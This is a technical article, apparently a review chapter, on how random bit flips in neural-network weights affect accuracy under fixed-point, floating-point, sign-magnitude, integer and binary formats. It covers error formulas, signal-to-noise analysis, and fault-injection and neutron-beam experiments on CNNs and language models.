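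Flipping the sign bit causes the largest single-bit error, 2^m, which is half the range R plus half a step. If several bits of the same number flip, their errors add, but the total can't exceed R, because every bit pattern represents a value within the range and fixed point has no infinity or NaN. This limit also holds when flips are not independent. For example, if a faulty HBM driver scrambles 32 neighbouring bits, the result is four wrong INT8 weights, each still within the range.

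The weight 0.1, which Q0.7 stores as 13/128 = 0.1015625, shows the effect of each flip:

| Worth of the flipped bit | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (sign) | 0 to 1 | −0.898 |
| 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0.602 |
| 1/4 | 0 to 1 | 0.352 |
| 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0.227 |
| 1/16 | 1 to 0 | 0.039 |
| 1/32 | 1 to 0 | 0.070 |
| 1/64 | 0 to 1 | 0.117 |
| 1/128 | 1 to 0 | 0.094 |

Flipping one bit of a weight of about 0.1 gives at worst −0.898 in Q0.7, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁷ in FP32. But a typical flip changes the weight more in fixed point. Four of the eight possible flips in Q0.7 change the weight by more than its own size, while only three of the 32 in FP32 do. The average change over the eight bits in Q0.7 is about 0.25, or two and a half times the weight.

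Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP32 zero gives 2, and every other single-bit flip gives a magnitude below 10⁻¹⁸. In Q0.7, a single flip can turn zero into −1, 0.5 or 0.25. Fixed point therefore avoids the rare enormous errors of floating point but produces moderate errors more often.

### Where the binary point sits

The limit on the error is useful only if the format's range is close to the size of the data. Li and colleagues tested two 32-bit formats, Q5.26 and Q21.10, which differ in the position of the binary point. The highest integer bit is bit 30 in both, but it is worth 2^(30−26) = 16 in Q5.26 and 2^(30−10) = 1,048,576 in Q21.10. Flipping it in Q21.10 turns 16 into 1,048,592, an increase by a factor of about 65,500, which is as bad as a top-exponent flip in FP16. They found that flipping this bit changed the network's answer about 120 times as often in Q21.10 as in Q5.26.

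The narrower format is not always the right choice, because different layers need different ranges. When Li and colleagues ran the image classifier AlexNet without faults, the values in its first layer lay between −692 and 663, and those in its last layer between −5.5 and 15.8. The range of Q21.10 is about 3,000 times as wide as the first layer needs, but Q5.26 only reaches ±32, so the hardware saturates that layer's larger values. The tightest 32-bit formats that fit are Q10.21 for the first layer and Q4.27 for the last. If the whole network used Q10.21, a sign flip in the last layer would cause an error of 1,024 instead of 16.

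Moving the binary point one place to the left halves the value of each bit, so a flip causes half the error. It also halves the step between adjacent values, which makes rounding more accurate. The only drawback is that the largest values may no longer fit.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, got the same effect without changing the format. They multiplied all the weights in a layer by a constant before storing them as 8-bit fixed-point numbers, and divided by the same constant after reading them back. The division also shrinks any error a flip caused while the weights were stored. They call the format Q2.5, but the range they give, −2 to 1.984, is that of Q1.6.

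In one experiment, bits were flipped in four image classifiers at p = 10⁻⁴, with ten trials each. ResNet-50 classified 14.4% of images correctly when the largest weight in each layer was stored as 1.0 and 68.8% when it was stored as 1.97, compared with 72.3% without faults. The same change raised the other three networks' accuracy by 31 to 52 percentage points. In a separate test on ResNet-18, accuracy dropped sharply when scaling pushed the largest weights beyond the format's range.

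### The expected squared error

Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected squared error for integer weights as well as for floating point. Multiplying their result by Δ² converts it to fixed point. For a neuron whose weights each have B bits in two's complement,

    E[(y′ − y)²]  =  p(1 − p) × Δ² × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ xᵢ²  +  p² × ( Σ xᵢ (2wᵢ + Δ) )²

The first part comes from adding the variances contributed by each bit. Bit k flips with probability p, and a flip changes the weight by ±Δ × 2^k, so the bit contributes a variance of p(1 − p) × Δ² × 4^k. The sign bit has a negative place value, but squaring removes the minus sign. The sum 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1) is (4^B − 1)/3, which gives the formula.

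The part with p² is tiny at realistic error rates. Leaving it out, the expected squared error of a single weight is

    p × Δ² × (4^B − 1)/3  ≈  p × R²/3

because R = Δ(2^B − 1). The approximation is within 1% for 8 bits and about 12% too low for 4 bits. In Q0.7 the expected squared error is 1.33p. For a weight of 0.1 in FP32 it is roughly p × 10⁷⁵.

Even a limited error can be larger than the weight. At a bit error rate of p = 1%, the root-mean-square error of a Q0.7 weight is 0.115, which exceeds the example weight of 0.1.

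Since the error power grows with R², halving the range cuts it to a quarter, as would cutting the bit error rate to a quarter. In the experiment on ResNet-50, storing the largest weight as 1.97 instead of 1.0 reduced the error power by a factor of 3.9. Accuracy rose from 14% to 69%, which is plausible because networks often fail over a narrow range of error rates. One 8-bit network that Stutz and colleagues trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, got 11% of the images wrong at p = 0.5% and 69% wrong at p = 1.5%.

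The number of bits has almost no effect on the error power when the format has to cover the same range of weights. Changing a layer from INT8 to INT4 makes the step 17 times as large and raises the error power by about 12%. INT4 has half as many bits to flip, but each flip causes a larger error on average. Bacellar and colleagues conclude from the factor 4^B that lower precision is more resilient, which is true of integers with the same step.

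Stutz and colleagues trained 8-bit and 4-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same limit on the size of the weights. The 8-bit classifier's error rose from 4.8% without bit flips to 7.0% at p = 0.5%, and the 4-bit classifier's rose from 5.3% to 7.7%. Lower precision therefore saves memory but has little effect on resilience.

The sign bit accounts for three quarters of the error power and, together with the bit next to it, 94%. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) was early to note that a plain binary expansion avoids the exploding weights of floating point but leaves some bits far more vulnerable than others, which could make a network's behaviour less predictable.

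### The signal-to-noise ratio

Whether an error matters depends on how large the weights are. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average squared weight with the average squared error:

    SNR  =  E[w²] / (p × R²/3)  =  3 × E[w²] / (p × R²)

Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels (dB), as ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 dB, the errors are as large as the weights.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula because a layer with a thousand times as many weights has a thousand times as many flips but also a thousand times as much signal. A fixed-point network can therefore in principle grow without becoming more fragile, whereas an FP32 or BF16 network with a thousand times as many weights needs an error rate a thousand times lower to keep the same risk.

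A network can still become more fragile as it gets deeper. Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model in which every layer adds the same error power and multiplies the error power from earlier layers by a constant. If that constant is 1, thirty layers accumulate thirty times the error power of one. If it is below 1, the total levels off, and if it is above 1, the total grows exponentially. Real networks don't have the same constant in every layer, so the model only shows what kinds of behaviour are possible.

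The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also depends on how evenly the weights fill the range. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes this with the crest factor, the ratio of the largest weight in a group to the root-mean-square weight. If the range runs from minus the largest weight to plus the largest, the SNR under bit flips is 3/(4p × crest factor²). At p = 1%, that is 9.2 dB for a crest factor of 3 and 0.7 dB for a crest factor of 8. An outlier that doubles the range lowers the SNR of every other weight in the group by 6 dB.

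Outliers worsen rounding error and flip error by the same number of decibels, but extra bits can make up for only the rounding error, because flip error depends on the range and not on the step. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a group of 8-bit weights with no outliers has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 53 dB, so losing 18 dB to a crest factor of 8 is tolerable. A 4-bit group starts at just under 28 dB and loses most of it.

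Fixed point's advantage over floating point depends almost entirely on the top exponent bit of the floating-point value. When Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested FP32 and FP16 under the assumption that this bit never flipped, the floating-point networks were more robust than the fixed-point ones. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh therefore compared their scaling constants at p = 10⁻³ for floating point and 10⁻⁴ for fixed point.

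### The second-order bias

The p² part of the formula describes a systematic error. Flips change each weight by −p(2w + Δ) on average, so the average corrupted weight is (1 − 2p)w − pΔ. Flips tend to pull large weights towards zero because large positive weights have more 1s in their high bits that can flip to 0, and large negative weights have more 0s there that can flip to 1.

Adding this up over a neuron gives a bias of −p(2y + ΔΣxᵢ). The 2y part multiplies the neuron's output by 1 − 2p, a 2% reduction at p = 1%. This does little harm because the outputs of all neurons in the layer shrink by the same proportion.

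Bacellar and colleagues warn that bias accumulates in wide layers, but they compare the squared error, which grows as n² for n inputs, with the unsquared signal. If the signal grows as n, its square also grows as n², so the ratio of squared error to squared signal doesn't get worse as the layer widens.

The ΔΣxᵢ part is small, though it can grow in proportion to n even when positive and negative weights cancel in y. Its power is at most about 3pn/4^B relative to the random error. With 1,000 inputs and p = 1%, that is 0.05% for 8-bit weights and about 12% for 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, it would exceed the random error at around 8,000 inputs. Large language models can be that wide, but a 1% error rate is unrealistic for the memory they run on.

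### Checking the formula

The formula can be checked against rounding, the other source of error in a fixed-point network. When rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their average square is Δ²/12. Dividing the error power from flips by this gives

    4p × (4^B − 1)

Both the step and the weights cancel out. For 8 bits and p = 1% the ratio is 2,621, or 34.2 dB.

Stutz and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a trained 8-bit network. The signal-to-noise ratio was 33.6 dB with rounding alone and −0.65 dB with random bit errors at p = 1%, a gap of 34.25 dB. They also measured two lower error rates, and a second network whose weights they had limited to ±0.1 during training:

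| Bit error rate | Gap from the formula | Ordinary network | Network with limited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14.2 dB | 14.4 dB | 14.0 dB |
| 0.1% | 24.2 dB | 24.3 dB | 24.0 dB |
| 1% | 34.2 dB | 34.3 dB | 33.9 dB |

All six measurements are within 0.3 dB of the formula, which has no adjustable parameters. Stutz and colleagues simulated independent flips, as the formula assumes, so the agreement shows that the derivation is right but not how well independent flips describe a real chip.

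The negative ratio at p = 1% implies a range about 19 times the root-mean-square weight, so most weights in that network used only a small part of the range.

Communications engineers have known this result for decades, because telephone signals sent as a series of integers have the same problem when the line corrupts some of the bits. *Transmission Errors and Forward Error Correction in Embedded Differential Pulse Code Modulation* (Goodman and Sundberg, 1983) derives formulas for the combined effect of rounding and transmission errors on speech. LNTwww's *Exercise 4.4Z*, from an online communications engineering course, gives the signal-to-noise ratio for N-bit samples as 1/(2^(−2N) + 4p), where 2^(−2N) is the noise from rounding and 4p is the noise from bit errors. The ratio of bit-error noise to rounding noise is therefore 4p × 4^N, which is the same result apart from the −1.

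The ratio equals 1 at p ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ for 8 bits and at p ≈ 0.1% for 4 bits. Below those rates, flips add less error power than the rounding that the network already tolerates. At p = 10⁻⁹, where every run of the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B fell to chance, flips in INT8 weights would add about 1/3,800 of the rounding error. An INT8 model of that size would have about 64 flipped bits, 8 of them sign bits. This estimate assumes that the scale factors stay intact and that the average error is a fair guide to the harm. The second assumption is less certain when the error is concentrated in a few weights.

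### Two's complement, offset and sign-magnitude

The calculation so far assumes two's complement. Another way to represent negative weights is to add an offset, such as 128, so that no stored integer is negative. The top bit is then worth +128 steps instead of −128, but squaring removes the sign, so the expected squared error under symmetric flips is the same. With an offset of 128, the two encodings differ only in that the top bit is inverted, so flipping the same bit produces the same wrong weight in both.

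Stutz and colleagues nevertheless found a difference between signed and unsigned integers. For ranges not centred on zero, the network with unsigned integers had an error of 17% at p = 0.5%, and the one with signed integers had 41%. At p = 0.05% and below, the signed version did slightly better. The squared error can't explain either result. They trained a separate network for each version, so part of the difference may come from chance variation in training.

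Offset and two's complement encodings behave differently when flips in one direction are more common. On one chip that Stutz and colleagues profiled, 3.44% of bits were prone to flip from 0 to 1, and 1.09% from 1 to 0. In 8-bit two's complement, the sign bit's place value of −128 nearly cancels the +127 total of the other seven bits, so the excess of 0-to-1 flips causes almost no average shift. In the offset encoding, all the place values are positive, and a weight near the middle of the range moves up on average by (3.44% − 1.09%)/2, or about 1.2% of the range. This shift is small compared with the random errors in a single weight, but it has the same sign for every weight, so it adds up in a neuron whose inputs are all non-negative, as they are after ReLU.

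Sign-magnitude encoding makes a much bigger difference. It stores the sign in one bit and the absolute value in the rest, so flipping the sign bit turns w into −w. The expected squared error of a weight becomes

    p × ( 4w² + Δ² × (4^(B−1) − 1)/3 )  ≈  4pw² + p × R²/12

In sign-magnitude format, the expected squared error for a small weight is about a quarter of the two's-complement figure. The sign bit accounts for three quarters of the error in two's complement, but flipping it in sign-magnitude changes a small weight very little. For a weight of 0.1 in an 8-bit format with a step of 1/128, the expected squared error is 0.37p in sign-magnitude and 1.33p in two's complement, where p is the bit error rate.

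Flipping the sign bit changes a weight w by 2|w| in sign-magnitude and by about M in two's complement, where M is the largest value the format can hold. Sign-magnitude therefore has the larger error when |w| is above M/2. Its worst possible error is 2M, twice that of two's complement. Trained networks have very few weights that large.

Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, tested two's complement and sign-magnitude on six networks, including ResNet-50, two versions of the image classifier VGG and a recurrent network for spoken digits. They flipped random weight bits at 50 error rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³, with 20 trials at each, and looked for the highest rate at which the network's error rose by less than 0.5% of its original value. Sign-magnitude raised that rate by up to ten times compared with two's complement. They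 also simulated two's complement with a sign bit that never flipped. Sign-magnitude matched this version on three networks and came within 20% of it on the other three.

A tenfold gain is more than the squared error predicts, since a quarter of the error power should allow about four times the error rate. This is probably because the average does not show the effect of a few very large errors. In two's complement, the accuracy of the smaller VGG network began to fall quickly at about p = 2 × 10⁻⁷, where only one sign bit in five million flips. At that rate, a few weights that are each wrong by half the range probably cause most of the accuracy loss, and sign-magnitude removes those errors. The formula is more accurate at high error rates, where many moderate errors add up.

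Pyne and colleagues also trained 20 copies of the smaller VGG network that differed only in their random seeds. At the strictest accuracy thresholds, the error rate a copy could tolerate varied by a factor of up to 4 in two's complement and 2.6 in sign-magnitude. At a looser threshold, where the network's error had risen by 10%, the spread was more than six times smaller for sign-magnitude. The tolerance measured on a single trained network can therefore be off by a factor of several, and small differences between published results may not be meaningful.

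### Binary weights

In the extreme case, a weight has a single bit, with 0 standing for −1 and 1 for +1. Every flip turns w into −w, an error of exactly 2. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) models flips by multiplying the weights by a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and applies these patterns during training at flip rates from 1% to 20% to make the networks more robust.

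For binary weights, Bacellar and colleagues derive

    E[(y′ − y)²]  =  4p(1 − p) × Σ xᵢ²  +  4p² × y²

This agrees with the integer formula for B = 1 and a step of 2, apart from a small offset in the bias. The bias now only shrinks the output, by a factor of 1 − 2p. This has no effect if the neuron outputs only the sign of its sum, as neurons in many binary networks do.

Every binary weight has a squared size of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/(4p), or 14 dB at p = 1%. The 8-bit network that Stutz and colleagues measured had −0.65 dB at the same rate. Binary weights do better because they all sit at the ends of their range, whereas most 8-bit weights are small numbers in a range wide enough for a few large ones. Bacellar and colleagues rank binary weights as the most resilient format because their errors are small and uniform, but 8-bit weights spread evenly over their range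 would have the same signal-to-noise ratio, since their average square is R²/12.

Flips still change the results of a binary network. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs of −1 or +1 and its sums are spread as they would be with random weights. At p = 1%, the sum is typically about 32 in size and the error about 6, so the output changes sign about 6% of the time. This fraction stays the same for wider neurons, because the sum and the error both grow with the square root of the number of inputs.

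## Experiments that compare the formats

Li and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2017. They simulated the arithmetic units of an accelerator and flipped bits in the latches, which store numbers between steps of a calculation. They ran 3,000 trials per latch, with one flip in each trial. They tested AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the much smaller ConvNet, which sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten. Each network ran in six formats: 64-bit floating point, FP32, FP16, Q21.10, Q5.26 and Q5.10.

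A flip counted as harmful if it changed the network's top answer. This measure doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right, so it leaves out any accuracy lost because of the format itself.

### Which fixed point?

In AlexNet, 7.19% of flips were harmful in Q21.10 and 0.38% in FP32. The rate in Q5.26 was about 240 times lower than in Q21.10, or roughly 0.03%. Although both fixed-point formats are 32 bits wide, like FP32, Q21.10 had 19 times FP32's rate of harmful flips and Q5.26 had about a thirteenth of it. The factor of 240 is approximate because the smallest error bar in these tests was 0.01 percentage points, a third of the Q5.26 rate. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, gives the factor as 260 and in one place describes the two formats as floating point. The 2017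 paper with the original measurements defines them as fixed point.

Li and colleagues also worked out how often the arithmetic units would fail in normal use. They multiplied the harmful share by the number of latch bits and by the natural error rate, which gives failures per billion hours (FIT):

| Format | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
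| FP16 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Q21.10 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Q5.26 | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Q5.10 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

For scale, the car-safety standard ISO 26262 allows an entire chip fewer than 10 FIT.

In the three larger networks, the formats with five integer bits did best, Q21.10 did worst, and floating point came in between. Li and colleagues conclude that a designer should pick a format with just enough range and precision.

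Range can't fully explain the results, though, because FP32 reaches 10³⁸ and still did far better than Q21.10, which stops at about 2 million. The number of bits that can cause large errors also matters. In Q21.10, 12 of the 32 bits are worth 1,024 or more, which is larger than any value in a fault-free run of AlexNet. In an FP32 number below 2, only the top exponent bit can cause a comparable error.

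In floating point, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the network's answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. In fixed point, only the integer bits were vulnerable. This explains why Q5.10 and Q5.26 have the same failure rate in AlexNet although Q5.26 has twice as many bits. The extra 16 bits are all fractional, and flipping them has no noticeable effect.

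ConvNet is the exception. Q5.26 was no better than FP32 on this network, and the 16-bit formats, both fixed and floating point, failed about half as often as the 32-bit ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network's few layers and ten output classes, which make the ranking of the classes easy to change.

The fit between format and data probably also matters. Values in ConvNet's first layer lie between −1.45 and 1.38, so flipping the top integer bit of Q5.26 changes a value by 16, more than ten times the largest normal magnitude. In AlexNet, the range of Q5.26 is too narrow for the first layer's values, so saturation also limits the size of the errors. None of the six formats closely fitted ConvNet's values, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fixed-point format with a narrow range would have done on that network.

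Li and colleagues tested flips in on-chip buffers on a model of an accelerator called Eyeriss. The results followed the same pattern across formats, but failure rates were usually higher because buffers are large and the hardware reads each value several times.

### How layers hide errors

Most flips in these experiments never affected the network's answer. ReLU limits the damage from errors that push a value below zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, which discards any errors in the other values. In the FP16 version of AlexNet, these two operations removed an average of 84% of the errors before the last layer. Of the errors that reached that layer, about 5.5% changed the top answer.

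ReLU and max pooling do not help against large positive errors, because ReLU passes them on and max pooling selects the largest value in each patch. Li and colleagues sampled faulty values and found that 80% of those that changed the network's answer lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with under 10% of those that did not change it.

Normalisation helps with large errors. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise after each of their first two layers, dividing every value by a quantity that grows with the size of the values around it, so a huge value produces a huge divisor. Flips in those two layers rarely changed the answer. Li and colleagues also flipped bits in the first layer of each network, using 64-bit floating point, and measured how far the activations in later layers were from their correct values. The distance dropped sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed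 about the same from layer to layer in NiN and ConvNet, which have no normalisation.

Bit flips in the last layers are more likely to change a network's answer because few later computations can mask the error. In the networks that end with fully connected layers, where every value feeds every output, flips in those layers changed the answer more often than flips in most earlier layers.

Huang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in language models. They flipped a bit in one of Phi-3.5-mini's 32 transformer blocks at a time while the model produced its first output word. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a flip in one of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with a flip in one of the last three.

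The type of layer made more difference. Inside a block, one layer expands each vector from 3,072 numbers to 16,384, and a later layer compresses it back. Flips in the expanding layer did the least harm. Flips in the compressing layer of the last block lowered the score on BoolQ's yes/no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error across many values, diluting it, while compression concentrates it.

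### Faulty weights

In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* (2020), Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues flipped bits in the stored weights of LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its weights all lie between −0.6 and 0.6.

In each trial they converted a weight to the format under test, inverted one bit, converted the result back to FP32, and ran 2,023 images with the wrong weight in place. The arithmetic was always FP32, so only the storage format differed. They called a flip unsafe if it changed the top answer or moved its confidence by more than 5%. The table gives the share of unsafe flips relative to FP32, calculated from their averages:

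| Format | Total bits | First layer | Largest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Q15.16 | 32 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Q7.8 | 16 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Q1.16 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Q1.8 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Q1.4 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The formats with 15 and 7 integer bits did worse than FP32, and all three formats with one integer bit did better. This agrees with the AlexNet results, although the network and type of fault differ. The weights never exceed 0.6, but Q15.16 covers ±32,768, so half of its bits can change a weight by 1 or more. Ruospo and colleagues cite an earlier test with the fault-injection tool Ares, in which a format with two integer bits was ten times as fault-tolerant as one with three.

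The short Q1.4 format lost much of its advantage. It also reduced the network's accuracy by nearly 3% before any bit flips, while Q1.8 and Q1.16 had no effect on it. Coarse rounding probably leaves the network closer to a wrong answer, so a small additional error is enough to cause one.

In FP32, flips in the weights of the two convolutional layers were about twice as likely to be unsafe as flips in the fully connected layers, the opposite of the pattern in the latch experiments. The likely reason is that a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per image.

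In *Investigating data representation for efficient and reliable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues extended the work to YOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They concluded that fixed point gave the best balance of memory use and resilience. They cut LeNet-5's memory use to a quarter without retraining, and 0.45% of faults were critical.

Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *On the resilience of representative and novel data formats in CNNs*, used LeNet-5 to compare FP32 and INT8 with posits, a newer alternative to standard floating point. A posit uses a field of varying length for the scale, which leaves more digits of precision for numbers near 1. INT8 was the most reliable format, followed by FP32 and then posits. Posits may have been less reliable because a bit flip in the varying-length field can change where the other fields begin.

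They also tested whether the average change in value from flipping a given bit position predicts how much harm the flip does. The two were related in all four formats, so the size of the numerical error is a reasonable guide to harm even for unusual formats.

### One fault or an equal bit error rate

Q1.8 and Q1.16 cover the same range, so in theory a weight should be about equally safe in either. But Ruospo and colleagues found about twice as many unsafe flips in Q1.8, and they warn that shortening the format can reduce reliability.

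Most of this difference arises because they flipped one random bit per trial, regardless of the format's width. Both formats have the same few dangerous high-order bits, but these make up a larger share of 10 bits than of 18, so a random flip is 1.8 times as likely to hit one in Q1.8. In the four layers they tested, the share of unsafe flips was 1.75 to 2.1 times as high in Q1.8.

A memory with a fixed bit error rate behaves differently, because a longer number also suffers more flips. If h is the chance that one random flip in a number is harmful and B is the number of bits, then for small p

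    expected harmful flips per number  =  p × B × h

A test with one flip per trial measures h, the probability that a flip causes harm, while a test at a fixed bit error rate measures the effect of B × h, where B is the number of bits. FP32 has four times as many bits as INT8, so at the same bit error rate INT8 is the worse choice only if each of its flips is more than four times as likely to cause harm.

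The choice changes the size of the advantage in the LeNet-5 data considerably. For the first layer:

| Format | Advantage over FP32 for one flip | Advantage over FP32 at an equal bit error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1.16 | 12 times | 22 times |
| Q1.8 | 6 times | 19 times |
| Q1.4 | 2 times | 10 times |

At an equal bit error rate, Q1.8 and Q1.16 perform nearly the same, as the theory predicts. Q1.4 still performs worse than both, so coarse rounding does have an effect, but a smaller one than it first appears.

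FP32 looks better than INT8 in tests that flip a single bit, because 23 of its 32 bits are in the mantissa, where a flip rarely matters. For example, the 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues lists the probability that a fault in AlexNet changes the answer as 0.0038 for FP32 and 0.008 for INT8, so INT8 seems about twice as fragile. Multiplying each probability by the number of bits in the format gives 0.12 for FP32 and 0.064 for INT8, which makes FP32 about twice as fragile.

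Neither comparison is reliable, because the two numbers come from different experiments. The FP32 figure comes from flips in the latches and buffers of a simulated accelerator, and the INT8 figure from flips in the finished output of a neuron. A flip in a latch may corrupt an intermediate value whose error is diluted by the rest of the sum, while a flip in the output corrupts the activation directly. The retrospective warns that the studies in its table did not use the same fault model or data type. The values in the table also vary widely between networks. The INT8 entries range from 0.0015 for the classifier VGG19 to 0.008 for AlexNet, and the FP32 entry for NiN is 0.0162, about four times the FP32 entry for AlexNet.

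Bacellar and colleagues compared FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4, INT2 and binary weights at equal bit error rates. They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty machines from their sound. They flipped bits in the parameters at a range of rates, with about 100 trials at each. For the integers they used one scale and one offset per layer, because integers without them were not accurate enough.

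The accuracy of floating-point networks collapsed at a bit error rate of about p = 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻³, FP32 and FP16 had lost about 62 percentage points of accuracy on average. The integer formats tolerated higher error rates than floating point, and binary networks kept a usable accuracy up to about 10⁻³.

The floating-point networks collapsed at about the bit error rate that a count of dangerous bits would predict. The network for the digit images has about 203,000 weights, so an average of two top exponent bits flip at p = 10⁻⁵. FP32 and FP16 have the same number of these bits, and they failed at similar bit error rates. Errors are smaller in FP16 than in FP32, but still large enough to ruin a small network without normalisation.

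The binary networks are harder to explain. At p = 10⁻³ only about 200 weights have the wrong sign, and by the formula for binary weights the signal is still 24 dB stronger than the error, so the networks should have lasted longer. Binary networks often keep some floating-point constants to normalise each neuron, and flips in these might explain why they didn't.

The binary networks were also slightly less accurate on spoken keywords without bit flips, so they were the better choice only once flips became common enough. In a separate test on convolutional networks, the lowest rate Bacellar and colleagues tried was p = 1%, and FP32, FP16 and FP8 had all fallen to chance at that rate. Networks built from small lookup tables instead of weights lost only about 2% of their accuracy at p = 10%, but current versions can't replace large convolutional networks or transformers.

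### Language models

Huang and colleagues compared number formats in language models and found that quantised integers recovered from bit flips better than FP16, FP32 or BF16. Their main experiments used FP16 and covered 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They tested the other formats in a smaller comparison.

Integers performed best even though a test with one bit flip per trial puts short formats at a disadvantage. The gap between INT8 and FP16 should be wider at an equal bit error rate, because an INT8 number has half as many bits that can flip.

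The clearest figures for integers come from a test of a mixed model. Huang and colleagues ran only the compressing layers of Phi-3.5-mini, the ones most sensitive to flips, in INT8 and left the rest in FP16. They then flipped a bit in a computed value while the model produced its first word:

| Test | Format | No fault | One flip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | FP16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 3.44 |
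| ARC | FP16 with INT8 layers | 84.39% | 83.01% | 1.38 |
| BoolQ | FP16 | 84.00% | 79.35% | 4.65 |
| BoolQ | FP16 with INT8 layers | 82.93% | 81.74% | 1.19 |

The INT8 layers cut the damage from a flip by more than half, but they also lower accuracy by about one percentage point when there are no flips. If a fraction f of the answers suffers a flip, the mixed model is more accurate on ARC only when 2.06 × f is greater than 0.81, so f must exceed 39%. On BoolQ the threshold is 31%. No ordinary server has faults in a third of its answers, so the gain in resilience would not justify the change on its own, although better quantisation methods might remove most of the accuracy loss.

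Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same FP16 weight of Phi-3.5-mini. Across 13 tasks, the model scored 65.5% on average without faults, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. The loss slightly more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points. Two random flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit, which is enough to explain most of the increase.

### Radiation tests

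Most evidence that quantised networks resist faults comes from simulations. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues, in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, point out that these mostly inject faults at a high level and leave out hardware details. Physical tests include those details but give less control over which bits flip. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, used electromagnetic pulses to compare FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4 weights. Aiming a pulse at a chip is closer to a deliberate attack than to a random fault, so particle-beam tests are more relevant here.

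In *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021) ran a small digit classifier on an FPGA in a neutron beam at Los Alamos. An FPGA is a chip whose configuration memory determines its circuits. They built the classifier in FP32, FP16 and INT8, and all three versions were 95% accurate. The INT8 version completed over six times as many runs between errors as the FP32 version.

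This result is limited evidence about number formats because the circuits also differed in size and speed. When a neutron flips a bit in the configuration memory of an FPGA, it changes the circuit, and the fault stays until someone reloads the memory. All the output errors that Libano and colleagues saw came from such lasting faults. A smaller circuit has fewer configuration bits to hit, and the INT8 circuit used 64% fewer resources than the FP32 one and produced 72% fewer errors per neutron. It was also faster, so fewer neutrons hit it during each run.

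The count of six also includes errors that changed the network's output values without changing its answer. These were more common in FP32. The third row of the table combines the first two:

| | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output errors per neutron (FP32 = 1) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Share of errors that changed the answer | 7% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Wrong answers per neutron (FP32 = 1) | 1 | about 2 | about 0.6 |

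If only wrong answers count as failures, INT8 has roughly three times as many successful runs between failures as FP32, not six. FP16 gave about twice as many wrong answers per neutron as FP32, even though its circuit was smaller. Libano and colleagues attribute this to FP16's larger share of sign and exponent bits, which is 6 out of 16, compared with 9 out of 32 in FP32.

They also found that accepting any output within 1% of the correct value would remove 43% of the tolerable errors in FP32, 8% in FP16 and none in INT8. Much of FP32's apparent fragility in a strict comparison therefore comes from negligible changes in the last digits.

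Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment*, tested weights in memory more directly. They stored the weights of LeNet-5 in a DRAM chip without error correction and exposed the chip to neutrons while a separate processor ran the network. In an earlier experiment, the same chip had held almost all of the program's data, including the variables that changed as it ran. The average accuracies were:

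| Contents of the exposed memory | Test | No fault | FP32 | INT16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases only | 1,000 images | 99.30% | 98.15% | 99.08% | 99.30% |
| Weights and biases only | 2,000 images | 99.15% | 94.21% | 99.15% | 99.15% |
| Almost all data | first set of 2,000 | 99.15% | 99.15% | 88.81% | 95.67% |
| Almost all data | second set of 2,000 | 98.85% | 98.85% | 97.88% | 85.84% |

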